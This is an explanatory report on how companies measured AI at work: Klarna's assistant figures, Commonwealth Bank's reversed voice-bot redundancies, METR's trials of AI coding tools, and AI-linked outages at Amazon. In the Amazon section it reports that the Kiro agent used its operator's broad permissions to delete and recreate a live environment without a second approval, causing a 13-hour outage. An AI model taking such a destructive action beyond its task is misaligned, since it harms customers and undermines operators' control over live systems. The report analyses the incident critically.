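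The rate Klarna uses to convert the assistant's work into a number of agents also seems to have changed. In a 2025 interview excerpted by OODA Loop, Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was handling about 1.3 million "errands" a month, which had previously taken about 800 people. That is roughly 1,600 per person, half the 2024 rate. One errand may take several conversations, or the assistant may have been handling harder questions by then. By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, but it wasn't necessarily helping more customers than in its first month.

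An agent-equivalent can also include customers who got no help. Call center managers call a contact "deflected" when an automated system ends it without involving a person. Suppose a chatbot gets 10,000 chats in a month and deflects 6,000 of them. Of those 6,000 customers, 4,500 got what they needed, 900 gave up, and 600 came back and reached an agent. If an agent handles 1,000 chats a month, the company could report any of the following.

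| What the company counts | Chats | Agents' worth of work |
|---|---|---|
| Chats that ended without a person | 6,000 | 6 |
| The same, without customers who came back and reached an agent | 5,400 | 5.4 |
| Chats that solved the problem | 4,500 | 4.5 |
| Solved chats, if they were easy and would have taken an agent half the usual time | 4,500 | 2.25 |

Cost savings don't show whether the service was good, because a company saves as much on a customer who gives up as on one who gets an answer. Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries is better evidence, since that measure should include customers who came back. However, it can't distinguish customers who got an answer from those who gave up, because neither group makes repeat inquiries.

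Satisfaction scores have a similar weakness. A customer asking when a payment is due is easier to please than one disputing a charge for a parcel that never came. If the assistant gets mostly the first kind, it should score higher than the human agents, and equal scores might mean that it does a worse job on the same question. Human agents' scores could also be lower if customers who dislike chatbots ask for a person and are already annoyed when they reach one. Klarna would need to compare similar questions, ideally by randomly assigning customers to the assistant or a person.

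It is also unclear how often Klarna has updated these measurements. In May 2025 a spokesperson said the assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had reduced repeat issues by 25%, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). All three figures match those from the first month, more than a year earlier (going from 11 minutes to 2 is an 82% improvement).

### Where the savings show up

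Klarna calculated its $40 million figure by comparing its 2024 budget for outside customer service suppliers with what it now expected to spend. This is a reasonable way to plan, but the result depends on whether the budget was realistic.

Klarna's IPO filings, examined by the newsletter Fintech Takes, show that customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The cost fell by $47 million (about 16%) in 2023, the year before Klarna launched its AI assistant, and by $37 million (about 15%) in 2024, the year it launched. The figures don't show whether the decline would have continued without the assistant, and they cover more than answering customers.

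In November 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant had saved the company $60 million. In the same quarter, customer service and operations cost $50 million, up from $42 million a year earlier. Both can be true, because Klarna had 32% more active customers and its cost per customer fell by about 10%. The claimed saving depends on the company's estimate of what it would have spent without the assistant, which outsiders cannot check.

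Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, suspected that Klarna promoted these savings with its share sale in mind. "They're almost the poster child for bad AI deployment," she told Customer Experience Dive. She said customers complained of generic answers and the assistant couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna maintained that satisfaction had not dropped.

### What Siemiatkowski admitted

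In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". News outlets took this as an admission that the AI had failed.

That may be right, but Siemiatkowski's next remark was about investing in "the quality of the human support". EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* reports that Klarna wanted the new recruits to replace the "few thousand human agents" it was still outsourcing. So at least part of the complaint seems to have been about cheap outsourced support, which Klarna had been buying long before it had a chatbot. Siemiatkowski later called the headlines wrong and said that the AI project was accelerating. He had a reason to say so, since he had just said publicly that the assistant did the work of hundreds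 of people.

The recruitment drive also started small, with two freelance agents and a pilot of what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup". People anywhere in Sweden could choose their own hours, and pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. He thought some of the workers might be Klarna customers. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna would still not replace employees who left, and that the company was "very much still AI-first".

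### Did Klarna fire 700 people and rehire them?

In the popular account, Klarna fired 700 people, replaced them with a chatbot, regretted it and hired them back. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* says the company laid off around 700 employees in 2022 "to make way for the new technology". In August 2026, Chum (2026) was still telling Polish readers, in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, that Klarna had fired hundreds of people after introducing AI in customer service.

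Klarna laid off staff in 2022. Siemiatkowski puts the number at around 800, blames a change in investors' mood, and says none of those laid off were customer service agents. The dates support him, because ChatGPT came out at the end of that year and Klarna announced its partnership with OpenAI in 2023. Most reports put the layoffs at about 700, a number also associated with the partnership. TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* noted in its headline that the two events were unconnected.

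Klarna's own workforce kept shrinking after the layoffs, from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive. In its filing for investors, Klarna attributes this partly to "leveraging AI", but in February 2024 a spokesperson told Hogg that AI did not directly explain the 2023 decline. The spokesperson's account of 2023 is probably more accurate, because the assistant didn't exist yet and Klarna had only just begun working with OpenAI. By the time of the filing, Klarna was trying to convince investors that AI made it more efficient.

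The claim that Klarna rehired workers is weaker still. There is no sign that the freelancers had worked for Klarna before, and a pilot with two people could not have reversed the loss of 700 jobs.

But the popular account is probably right that people lost work. If Klarna needed 700 fewer agents, its suppliers had 700 fewer positions to fill on its account. Some of those agents may have moved to another client, and others may have lost their jobs. Klarna could truthfully say that launching the assistant caused no layoffs among its employees, because the affected agents worked for its suppliers. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* doesn't show what happened to them, because the company used an EU exemption to publish a summary instead of full disclosures on its suppliers' workers.

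Customer Experience Dive reported that Klarna had laid off customer service representatives "with institutional knowledge", which contradicts Siemiatkowski's account. He may be biased, but other reports also describe the agents as outsourced. The disagreement may only be about whether ending a supplier's work counts as a layoff.

### Klarna in 2026

Klarna has not retreated from AI since. In February 2026, Siemiatkowski said he expected the workforce to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, Klarna would have about 1,200 employees after four years if it replaced none of them, so the forecast leaves room for some hiring.

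Klarna (2026) reported that its revenue per employee reached nearly $1.4 million in the first quarter of the year, four times the 2022 level. Companies like this measure because it makes them look efficient, but it leaves out people who work for suppliers. A company that outsourced its whole customer service department would see its revenue per employee jump without becoming more efficient. Klarna's customer service assistant can have had little direct effect on the figure, because the agents it replaced worked for suppliers and were never counted.

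By the third quarter, Klarna had 122 million active customers, 7% more than a year earlier, and revenue had grown by 12% to just over $1 billion. It reported a net loss of $65 million, but an adjusted operating profit of $21 million. On the same day in November, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal assistant that works through WhatsApp and iMessage. Any loss of customers to poor service has not stopped the company from growing.

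### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls its staff had to answer. Press reports at the time put the reduction at 2,000 calls a week.

The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, called this "an outright lie". Its members reported that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and getting team leaders to answer the phones. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says the bank refused to be open about call volumes, so the union took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

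Commonwealth Bank reversed the job cuts a few days before a hearing scheduled for August 25. A spokesperson told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The bank apologized to the 45 employees and let them choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another role in the bank, and leaving with a redundancy payment. The union said managers had admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

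The bank's claim and the union's claim can both be true. Suppose staff were answering 50,000 calls a week, then customers began making 55,000 and the bot handled 2,000 of them. Staff would now answer 53,000 calls, which is 2,000 fewer than without the bot but 3,000 more than before. A company that looks only at the calls its bot handles could easily conclude that it needs fewer staff while they are working overtime.

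The figure of 2,000 calls a week also seems too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. It works out to about nine calls a day for each worker. If a call takes 15 minutes, including the notes afterwards, 2,000 calls take 500 hours, or the work of about 13 people on Australia's standard 38-hour week. Breaks, training and holidays would raise that number, but probably not to 45. Maybe the calls were unusually long, or the bank expected the bot to take over many more calls.

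### When a job is redundant in Australia

Under section 389 of Australia's Fair Work Act 2009, a dismissal is a genuine redundancy only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the person's job because the business's needs have changed. The employer must also have consulted staff if an industry award or workplace agreement requires it. The redundancy isn't genuine if it would have been reasonable to move the person to another job in the business or in a related company.

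An employee whose redundancy is genuine can't claim unfair dismissal. If it isn't genuine, the employee can ask the Commission to decide whether the dismissal was harsh, unjust or unreasonable, and the Commission can order the employer to take them back or pay compensation.

The law lets employers replace workers with machines, and the government's explanatory notes to the original bill give the example of a machine that can now do the employee's job. The Commission generally leaves employers to decide how to run their business, so it wouldn't have asked whether a voice bot was a good idea. But an employer who claims that a machine has removed the need for a job has to be right about that. If calls were rising and team leaders were answering them, the bank still needed people to do the work, and it conceded this when it said the roles "were not redundant".

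The rule on moving people to other jobs became more useful to employees that same month, when the High Court decided *Helensburgh Coal v Bartley*, a coal mining case. The court held that the Commission may ask whether an employer could have given redundant employees the work its contractors were doing. The ruling could matter to a bank that cuts jobs while using outside suppliers, though it doesn't oblige the bank to bring the work back.

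The union brought its case to get the call data, and the bank resolved the dispute over the 45 jobs before the Commission had to rule on it. The case therefore gave other employers no ruling on how much evidence they need before they can say that an AI tool has replaced a worker.

### The bank's later cuts

The reversal covered 45 of about 2,400 contact center workers, and the bank went on to cut jobs elsewhere. Information Age reports that the bank cut about 300 jobs early in 2026, mostly in technology, and announced another 176 technology and engineering cuts in July. The union accused the bank of "fake redundancies", claiming that it was advertising similar roles in India, which the bank denied. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that in September the bank announced at least 172 more cuts and planned to move another 232 people to different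 roles.

The union counts more than 1,000 cuts for the year. The three rounds add up to about 650, so its total must include smaller rounds or people who moved within the bank. The bank says more than 500 people whose roles it cut in 2026 have found other jobs there. Both numbers could be accurate, and the number of people who left may be about half the union's total.

It is also hard to say how many of these cuts are due to AI. In 2025 the bank named a specific tool and effect, and its staff could check both. In September 2026 a spokesperson said only that "customer needs, technology and how we work continue to evolve", which could mean AI, offshoring or ordinary reorganization. Vague reasons are harder to disprove, so companies may have learned from the episode to be less specific. But the bank also used similarly vague language in 2025, alongside its claim about the bot.

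The bank has announced a $90 million program to train staff for an "AI-ready workforce". The union wants further commitments in the new enterprise agreement, the contract that sets employees' pay and conditions. It is asking for a better redundancy process, a commitment to train local workers for jobs in demand, and a pay rise of 5% a year. The bank and the union were still negotiating in September, and more than 3,000 workers had signed a petition against the bank's pay offer.

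By November, the heads of Australia's four biggest banks had faced two days of questions in parliament about thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

### Who noticed, and who could do something about it

The staff who answered Commonwealth Bank's phones knew that calls were rising before managers would admit it. Their union could demand the data, and a tribunal could hear the dispute. The process took weeks. Without the union, the 45 workers would probably have left with a payment, and the bank might have quietly hired more people or let customers wait longer.

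At Klarna, the outsourced agents who handled whatever the assistant couldn't were best placed to notice quality problems, but they worked for other companies and Klarna didn't have to consult them. Customers could complain or leave. The chief executive himself raised the quality problem, a year after boasting about the assistant, and he decided how serious it was and how much to do about it. He may have judged this well. If most questions are easy, a chatbot backed by human agents is sensible, and customers who got an answer in two minutes instead of eleven were better off.

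The decisions mostly hurt people who hadn't made them. The bank's 45 employees, some of whom had been there for decades, spent weeks worried that they might not be able to pay their bills, while their colleagues worked overtime. Klarna's customers got "lower quality" service, and agents employed by its suppliers lost work but weren't counted in its headcount. This is roughly the risk with so-so automation, where a company saves a little money and others bear most of the harm, though nobody outside Klarna has the data to say whether its assistant is that mediocre.

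Commonwealth Bank's mistake also led to bad publicity and an apology, and the bank lost the savings it had planned. It faced these consequences because the 45 workers were its own employees. If it had outsourced its call center as Klarna did, it could have ended or reduced a supplier's contract instead. The supplier would then have needed fewer people, so its redundancies might well have been genuine, and nobody would have had to show that the voice bot worked.

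## METR's trials of AI coding tools

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared software developers' guesses about how much time AI saved them with recorded times. The developers thought AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them down. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank had to make a similar guess about how much work their staff would have done without the new tool.

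### Why developers can't simply time themselves

A developer who fixes a bug in an hour with AI can't know how long the fix would have taken without it. Fixing the same bug again wouldn't help, because the developer already knows the solution. Comparing different tasks is also misleading, because people tend to use AI where they expect it to do well, and those may be easy tasks that would have gone quickly anyway.

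Counting output doesn't solve the problem, because the count can rise without more work getting done. AI can write wordier code that does the same job, and developers can split one change into several smaller ones.

Random assignment deals with the first problem. If a coin flip decides whether a developer may use AI on each task, easy and hard tasks should be split about equally between the two groups, and any large difference in time is probably due to the AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, also had developers describe each task before the assignment, so that AI couldn't change what counted as a task.

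Earlier experiments also used random assignment, but often with artificial tasks. In one, AI sped up developers writing a very simple web server by 56%. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unlike most programming and that models have probably been trained on a lot of similar code.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR recruited 16 experienced developers who work on large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. They listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR paid them $150 an hour.

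Coin flips determined that developers could use AI on 136 tasks but not on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

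Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The raw gap was 34%, but judging by the forecasts, the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder. The 19% figure corrects for this.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

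The developers forecast fairly accurately which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged AI specifically, and using it for dozens of hours barely changed their minds.

### Why AI slowed them down

Developers in this trial did not have to use AI, so any who noticed that it was wasting their time could have stopped. Becker and colleagues therefore count over-optimism about AI as one cause of the slowdown. They examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five.

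The other four concern the fit between the tools and the projects. The developers knew their code very well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. Much of what a developer needed to know was undocumented, such as why an odd line had to stay for the sake of older software. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. In the screen recordings, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its work and doing nothing visible.

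There is only weak evidence for some common explanations of the slowdown, including that developers were still learning to use Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, but the slowdown was similar for those who had, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, though hundreds of hours might have made a difference. Becker and colleagues also found little sign that developers had cheated or used outdated models.

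Another explanation, that working with AI took less effort, may deserve more attention than it got. Some developers said it did, and most kept using Cursor after the study, but Becker and colleagues list the explanation as unclear. If it is right, some developers may have been happy to take 19% longer and finish less tired, which is reasonable for them but perhaps not for an employer paying by the hour.

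The trial had only sixteen developers, all experts on mature projects with strict standards, so they weren't typical programmers. METR also asked them for tasks of two hours or less. The data are consistent with AI making tasks take anywhere from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been trivial. One developer, using Git hooks for the first time, thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. That may be true, but the trial showed that such estimates are unreliable. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results didn't show that AI fails to speed up most developers, or that later models wouldn't speed up the ones in the trial.

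### The developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with the latest tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex that can carry out a whole programming task. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they completed more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Developers | Tools from | Estimated effect of AI on time | Range consistent with the data |
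|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February–June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned | August 2025 onward | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 onward | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer ranges include zero, so the data alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. METR thought it likely that AI was saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, but it based this mostly on talking to them and called the trial's data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

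Developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

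Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts six of them to 95 minutes and the other four to 40, which reduces the total time by 27%. If the developer keeps the four tasks where AI helps most out of METR's trial, METR measures only the other six and finds a saving of 5%.

This is why METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. Some developers also failed to finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of theirs. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working by hand look quicker than it was. Other problems could push the estimates either way. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken, and some said the quality of their finished code differed with and without AI.

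The new recruits' small saving is a bit puzzling, because some of their projects were smaller and newer, and AI should help more on those if the explanations from the first trial are right. The returning developers may have learned to use the tools better, or the newcomers may have held back more tasks. The difference between the groups could also be chance, since their ranges overlap almost entirely.

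### Newer measurements of speed

METR's latest method lets every participant use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, gave people eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. It randomly assigned each person to work with either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

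Everyone had the same task and an AI, so nobody could hold back work or had a reason to refuse. However, the pilot can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI, and it covers only one task with an easily measured goal. Opus 4.6 was itself a 2026 model, so the result suggests that a speed measurement can go out of date in months.

Workers report larger gains in surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI sped up their work, and the median answer was three times. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The two can differ because people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project.

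There are good reasons to doubt these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be keener on AI than most. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group. In two cases, METR could check a claimed gain of ten times or more against the finished work, and it was confident that the claim was exaggerated. The respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, while the first trial was under way. They may have been right, since their work differed from that of the developers in the trial, but those developers had been just as confident.

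Anthropic's engineers may have gained more than most. The company reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July research note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that this implies individual researchers there have become more than twice as productive. Kwa relies on standard economic assumptions, and the amount of code is a poor measure of what the code achieves.

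METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic directly and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it describes the progress of a whole laboratory, which also depends on things like computing power. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

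*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare companies that adopted AI tools at different times. After adoption, developers produced more code, but output of finished software rose by less. With AI agents, the delay came from code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it is added to the codebase. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision.

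For example, a feature might take three hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour but lengthens the review to two and a half, the total falls from five hours to three and a half. The author could truthfully report writing code three times as fast, but the company would get the feature in 30% less time.

Reviewers have reason to be careful. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard set of automated tests. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither these two models nor four others met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees on its own work tasks. Speed and quality need separate tests. Neither METR trial followed the code after release, which is when Amazon ran into trouble.

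AI coding tools very probably save most developers time by now, but nobody has a good estimate of how much, partly because the tools have improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are also getting harder to measure.

### A true result with a short life

In July 2026, the Chinese portal Sina reported the first trial's result under the headline *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (roughly, "Writing code with AI cuts developers' efficiency by 19%"). The headline gave no date for the result, though by then the tools were more than a year old and METR had published its follow-up. The figure is also slightly wrong, because someone who takes 19% longer per task gets about 16% less done per hour.

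People who favor AI have made the opposite mistake. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), an April blog post, describes posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure came from ten developers, and METR had called the data unreliable.

Research summaries have the same problem. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity* (May 2026) combines 14 studies published between 2022 and 2025, so even the newest studies tested tools that developers have since replaced. The studies also measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity or related concepts, and a typical study uses five of them.

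The 2025 trial is fair evidence that companies were wrong to assume that spring that AI would speed up their most experienced programmers. It doesn't show that a tool on sale in late 2026 slows people down, so critics of such a tool need a newer test or an objection that doesn't depend on quality, such as job losses.

A tool that works in 2026 doesn't make sellers' promises from early 2025 true, and the customers who paid for it then still lost the time. Favorable results go out of date too, since a new version may behave differently. If a seller answers every bad result by pointing to the next version, no test can count against the product, because the next version will usually arrive before anyone has finished testing the last one.

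A company that wants to know whether its developers are faster could copy METR's pilot and randomly assign them one of two tools for the same work. It shouldn't rely on their own estimates. The gap between perceived and measured speed might persist after the tools of 2025 are replaced, because it depends on people as much as on software. But METR knows of no other study that has compared both speeds in the same developers, so this finding also dates from early 2025, and the gap's current size is unknown.

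## AI coding tools and outages at Amazon

AI coding tools contributed to several outages at Amazon in late 2025 and early 2026, while the company was pushing its developers to use them. They contributed less than many headlines suggested but more than Amazon has admitted.

### The 80% target

Amazon released Kiro, its own AI coding agent, in July 2025. That November, an internal memo made Kiro the recommended tool and ruled out supporting more tools from other companies, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the technology behind Amazon's online store, was one of the two people who signed the memo.

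Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to a Financial Times report cited in Telecom Live's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*. Its retail division wanted 80% of teams to adopt AI practices, and about 60% had done so by February 2026, according to an internal document described in People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates*. Managers expected most teams to release software three times as fast, and Amazon's most senior executives followed their progress. Some engineers objected to central mandates and unclear measures of success. Amazon said it doesn't centrally mandate specific tools.

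There is a sensible reason for such a target. Analyst Gil Luria told Fortune (2026) that most people won't try something new without an incentive. A developer who gave up on a weak tool in 2024 might not know how much the tools have improved.

But a weekly target counts a developer who asks AI one question the same as one whose agent writes code all week. It doesn't measure whether the code works, how long colleagues spend reviewing it, or whether the developer would have finished sooner without AI, as developers in METR's first trial would have.

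Raising the share of developers who use AI also means recruiting those it helps least. Suppose 60 of 100 developers use AI every week because it saves them time. To reach 80, their manager has to persuade 20 of the other 40, many of whom have probably tried it and stopped for a reason. Each new user raises the share by one percentage point, whether AI saves them an hour a week or wastes one.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Amazon's managers knew about the problem, because their document cites Goodhart's law, but it also tells them to "set clear adoption and engagement targets".

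A group of employees then built KiroRank, a leaderboard that ranked staff by their AI use and gave them badges. Some climbed it by having agents do pointless tasks, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Tokens are the pieces of text that models process and companies pay for. Several employees told 404 Media they had cheated, one of them after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon had told staff that token use wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but some thought managers were watching it anyway.

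*When the Agent Games Your Metric* (2026), which draws on experience building AI coding tools at Amazon, argues that adoption numbers are popular because they are easy to produce and explain to executives, and that it is much harder to prove a tool changed how people build software. Engineers have gamed line and commit counts for decades, but they had to write the code themselves. With an agent, they can inflate those counts with almost no effort.

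### Thirteen hours without a cost report

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division, let Kiro change a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the Financial Times' account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter.

AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer operating it, so Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, which Amazon described as "broader than expected". Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", the servers and settings that a program runs on. A second person would normally have had to approve such a change, but nobody did. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

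Engineers often keep a template from which software can rebuild an environment. Rebuilding may be the quickest way to repair a test system, but on a live system customers may lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

The only service affected was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, and only in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. Customers' own websites and databases there kept running. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

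The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute was over which division was affected. A senior AWS employee had described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

### The week the store broke

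The outages at Amazon's online store in March 2026 were far larger. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four high-severity incidents in one week. The table compares the December incident with the two March incidents for which internal documents give figures.

| Date | What went wrong | Part played by AI | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | Cost Explorer went down in one Chinese region | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | 13-hour interruption |
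| March 2, 2026 | Checkout showed wrong delivery times | Amazon's assistant Q was one of the triggers | 120,000 lost orders |
| March 5, 2026 | Shoppers couldn't check out or see prices | None, by Amazon's account | 6.3 million lost orders |

The March figures come from documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarized. According to the documents, a change released without the formal documentation and approval process caused the March 5 outage, which lasted about six hours. If the documents are right, the outage linked to AI accounted for about 2% of the orders lost on those two days.

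Treadwell used a regular weekly meeting on March 10 to examine what had gone wrong. The meeting's briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents" going back to the third quarter of 2025. The reference to AI was deleted before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Treadwell also wrote that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established, CNBC reported.

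According to Fortune (2026), Treadwell reportedly told staff in an email that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Elon Musk responded to the news with "Proceed with caution."

### What Amazon denied

In a post on March 11, Amazon said only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools "in any way". In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. None of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. It denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI. The company had given a similar explanation for the December incident, blaming "misconfigured access controls" that could have caused the same problem with any tool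 or with none.

Amazon's best argument is that AI will play some part in many incidents because so many engineers use it. One incident in four isn't suspicious at a company where most developers are supposed to use AI every week. Amazon also told the Financial Times after the December incident that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test that claim, outsiders would need the failure rates of AI-assisted changes and of other changes, and Amazon's replies include neither.

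Even if the two rates are equal, the push for speed could cause more outages. If one change in 1,000 causes an outage, a division that releases 2,000 changes a month has two outages. If it triples its releases and changes fail at the same rate, it has six. Reviewers also have three times as many changes to check. NDTV reports that the extra code engineers produced with AI had already caused problems in Amazon's reviews.

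Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because Amazon says in the same post that an engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice. That advice helped start the outage, though the missing safeguards may explain its size, which is perhaps what Amazon means.

The deleted reference doesn't prove a cover-up, because the author may have blamed AI too broadly in the first draft and a colleague may have corrected it. But Amazon's denial covers one week of incidents, while the note described a trend over several months, so the denial doesn't show that the note was wrong.

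The dispute over the sign-off rule may be about wording. Around the same time, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of its most critical retail systems. Engineers had to get two people to review each change to these systems, document it in an internal tool, and pass automated reliability checks. These rules applied whether or not AI had helped write the change, so Amazon could truthfully deny adding an approval rule for AI while tightening approval for all changes to these systems. Amazon told Canadian Occupational Safety (*Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. This does not establish whether Treadwell proposed a narrower rule or dropped the idea.

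### When an agent inherits its operator's permissions

Amazon blames the engineer for the December incident because a person with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand. This is true, but permissions do little harm when nobody uses them, and many employees can probably open systems they have forgotten about. An engineer who doesn't know they can delete an environment is unlikely to do so, whereas an agent running with their permissions may use any that seem to solve the problem. Giving an agent all of its operator's permissions breaks the long-standing security rule of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its job requires.

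The tool is partly to blame, since a competent engineer would probably have looked for a repair that kept the service running. But Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless the user configures it otherwise, so the engineer presumably either approved the deletion or had let Kiro act without asking. People under pressure to use an agent more and release software faster have a reason to stop reading its requests.

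Most of the fault, I think, lies with the rollout.

Amazon gave the agent its operator's access, and in both incidents that the Financial Times described, it allowed changes without a second person's approval. The March 5 outage apparently did not involve AI, but it had a similar weakness because one unapproved change could stop the whole store from taking orders. Amazon's fixes were mostly to access and review, and after December it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Adding this safeguard after an accident does not mean that Amazon had been negligent, but it would have been easy to add before giving agents access.

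Quinn (2026) objects in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Most of the people cut in October were middle managers, according to Roytburg, so many of them may not have been reviewers. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, doesn't consider the outages unusual for a large company and is more troubled that Amazon defended its AI tools by blaming its engineers. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, which gives it a reason to protect the tool's reputation.

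### Leaderboards come down

Amazon opened Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to staff in the spring of 2026, after developers complained that they were selling customers access to Claude Code through AWS but couldn't use it themselves, according to Tangermann in *Amazon Admits Its Flagship AI Coding Tool Isn’t Good Enough*. A spokesperson said teams were still "primarily using" Kiro.

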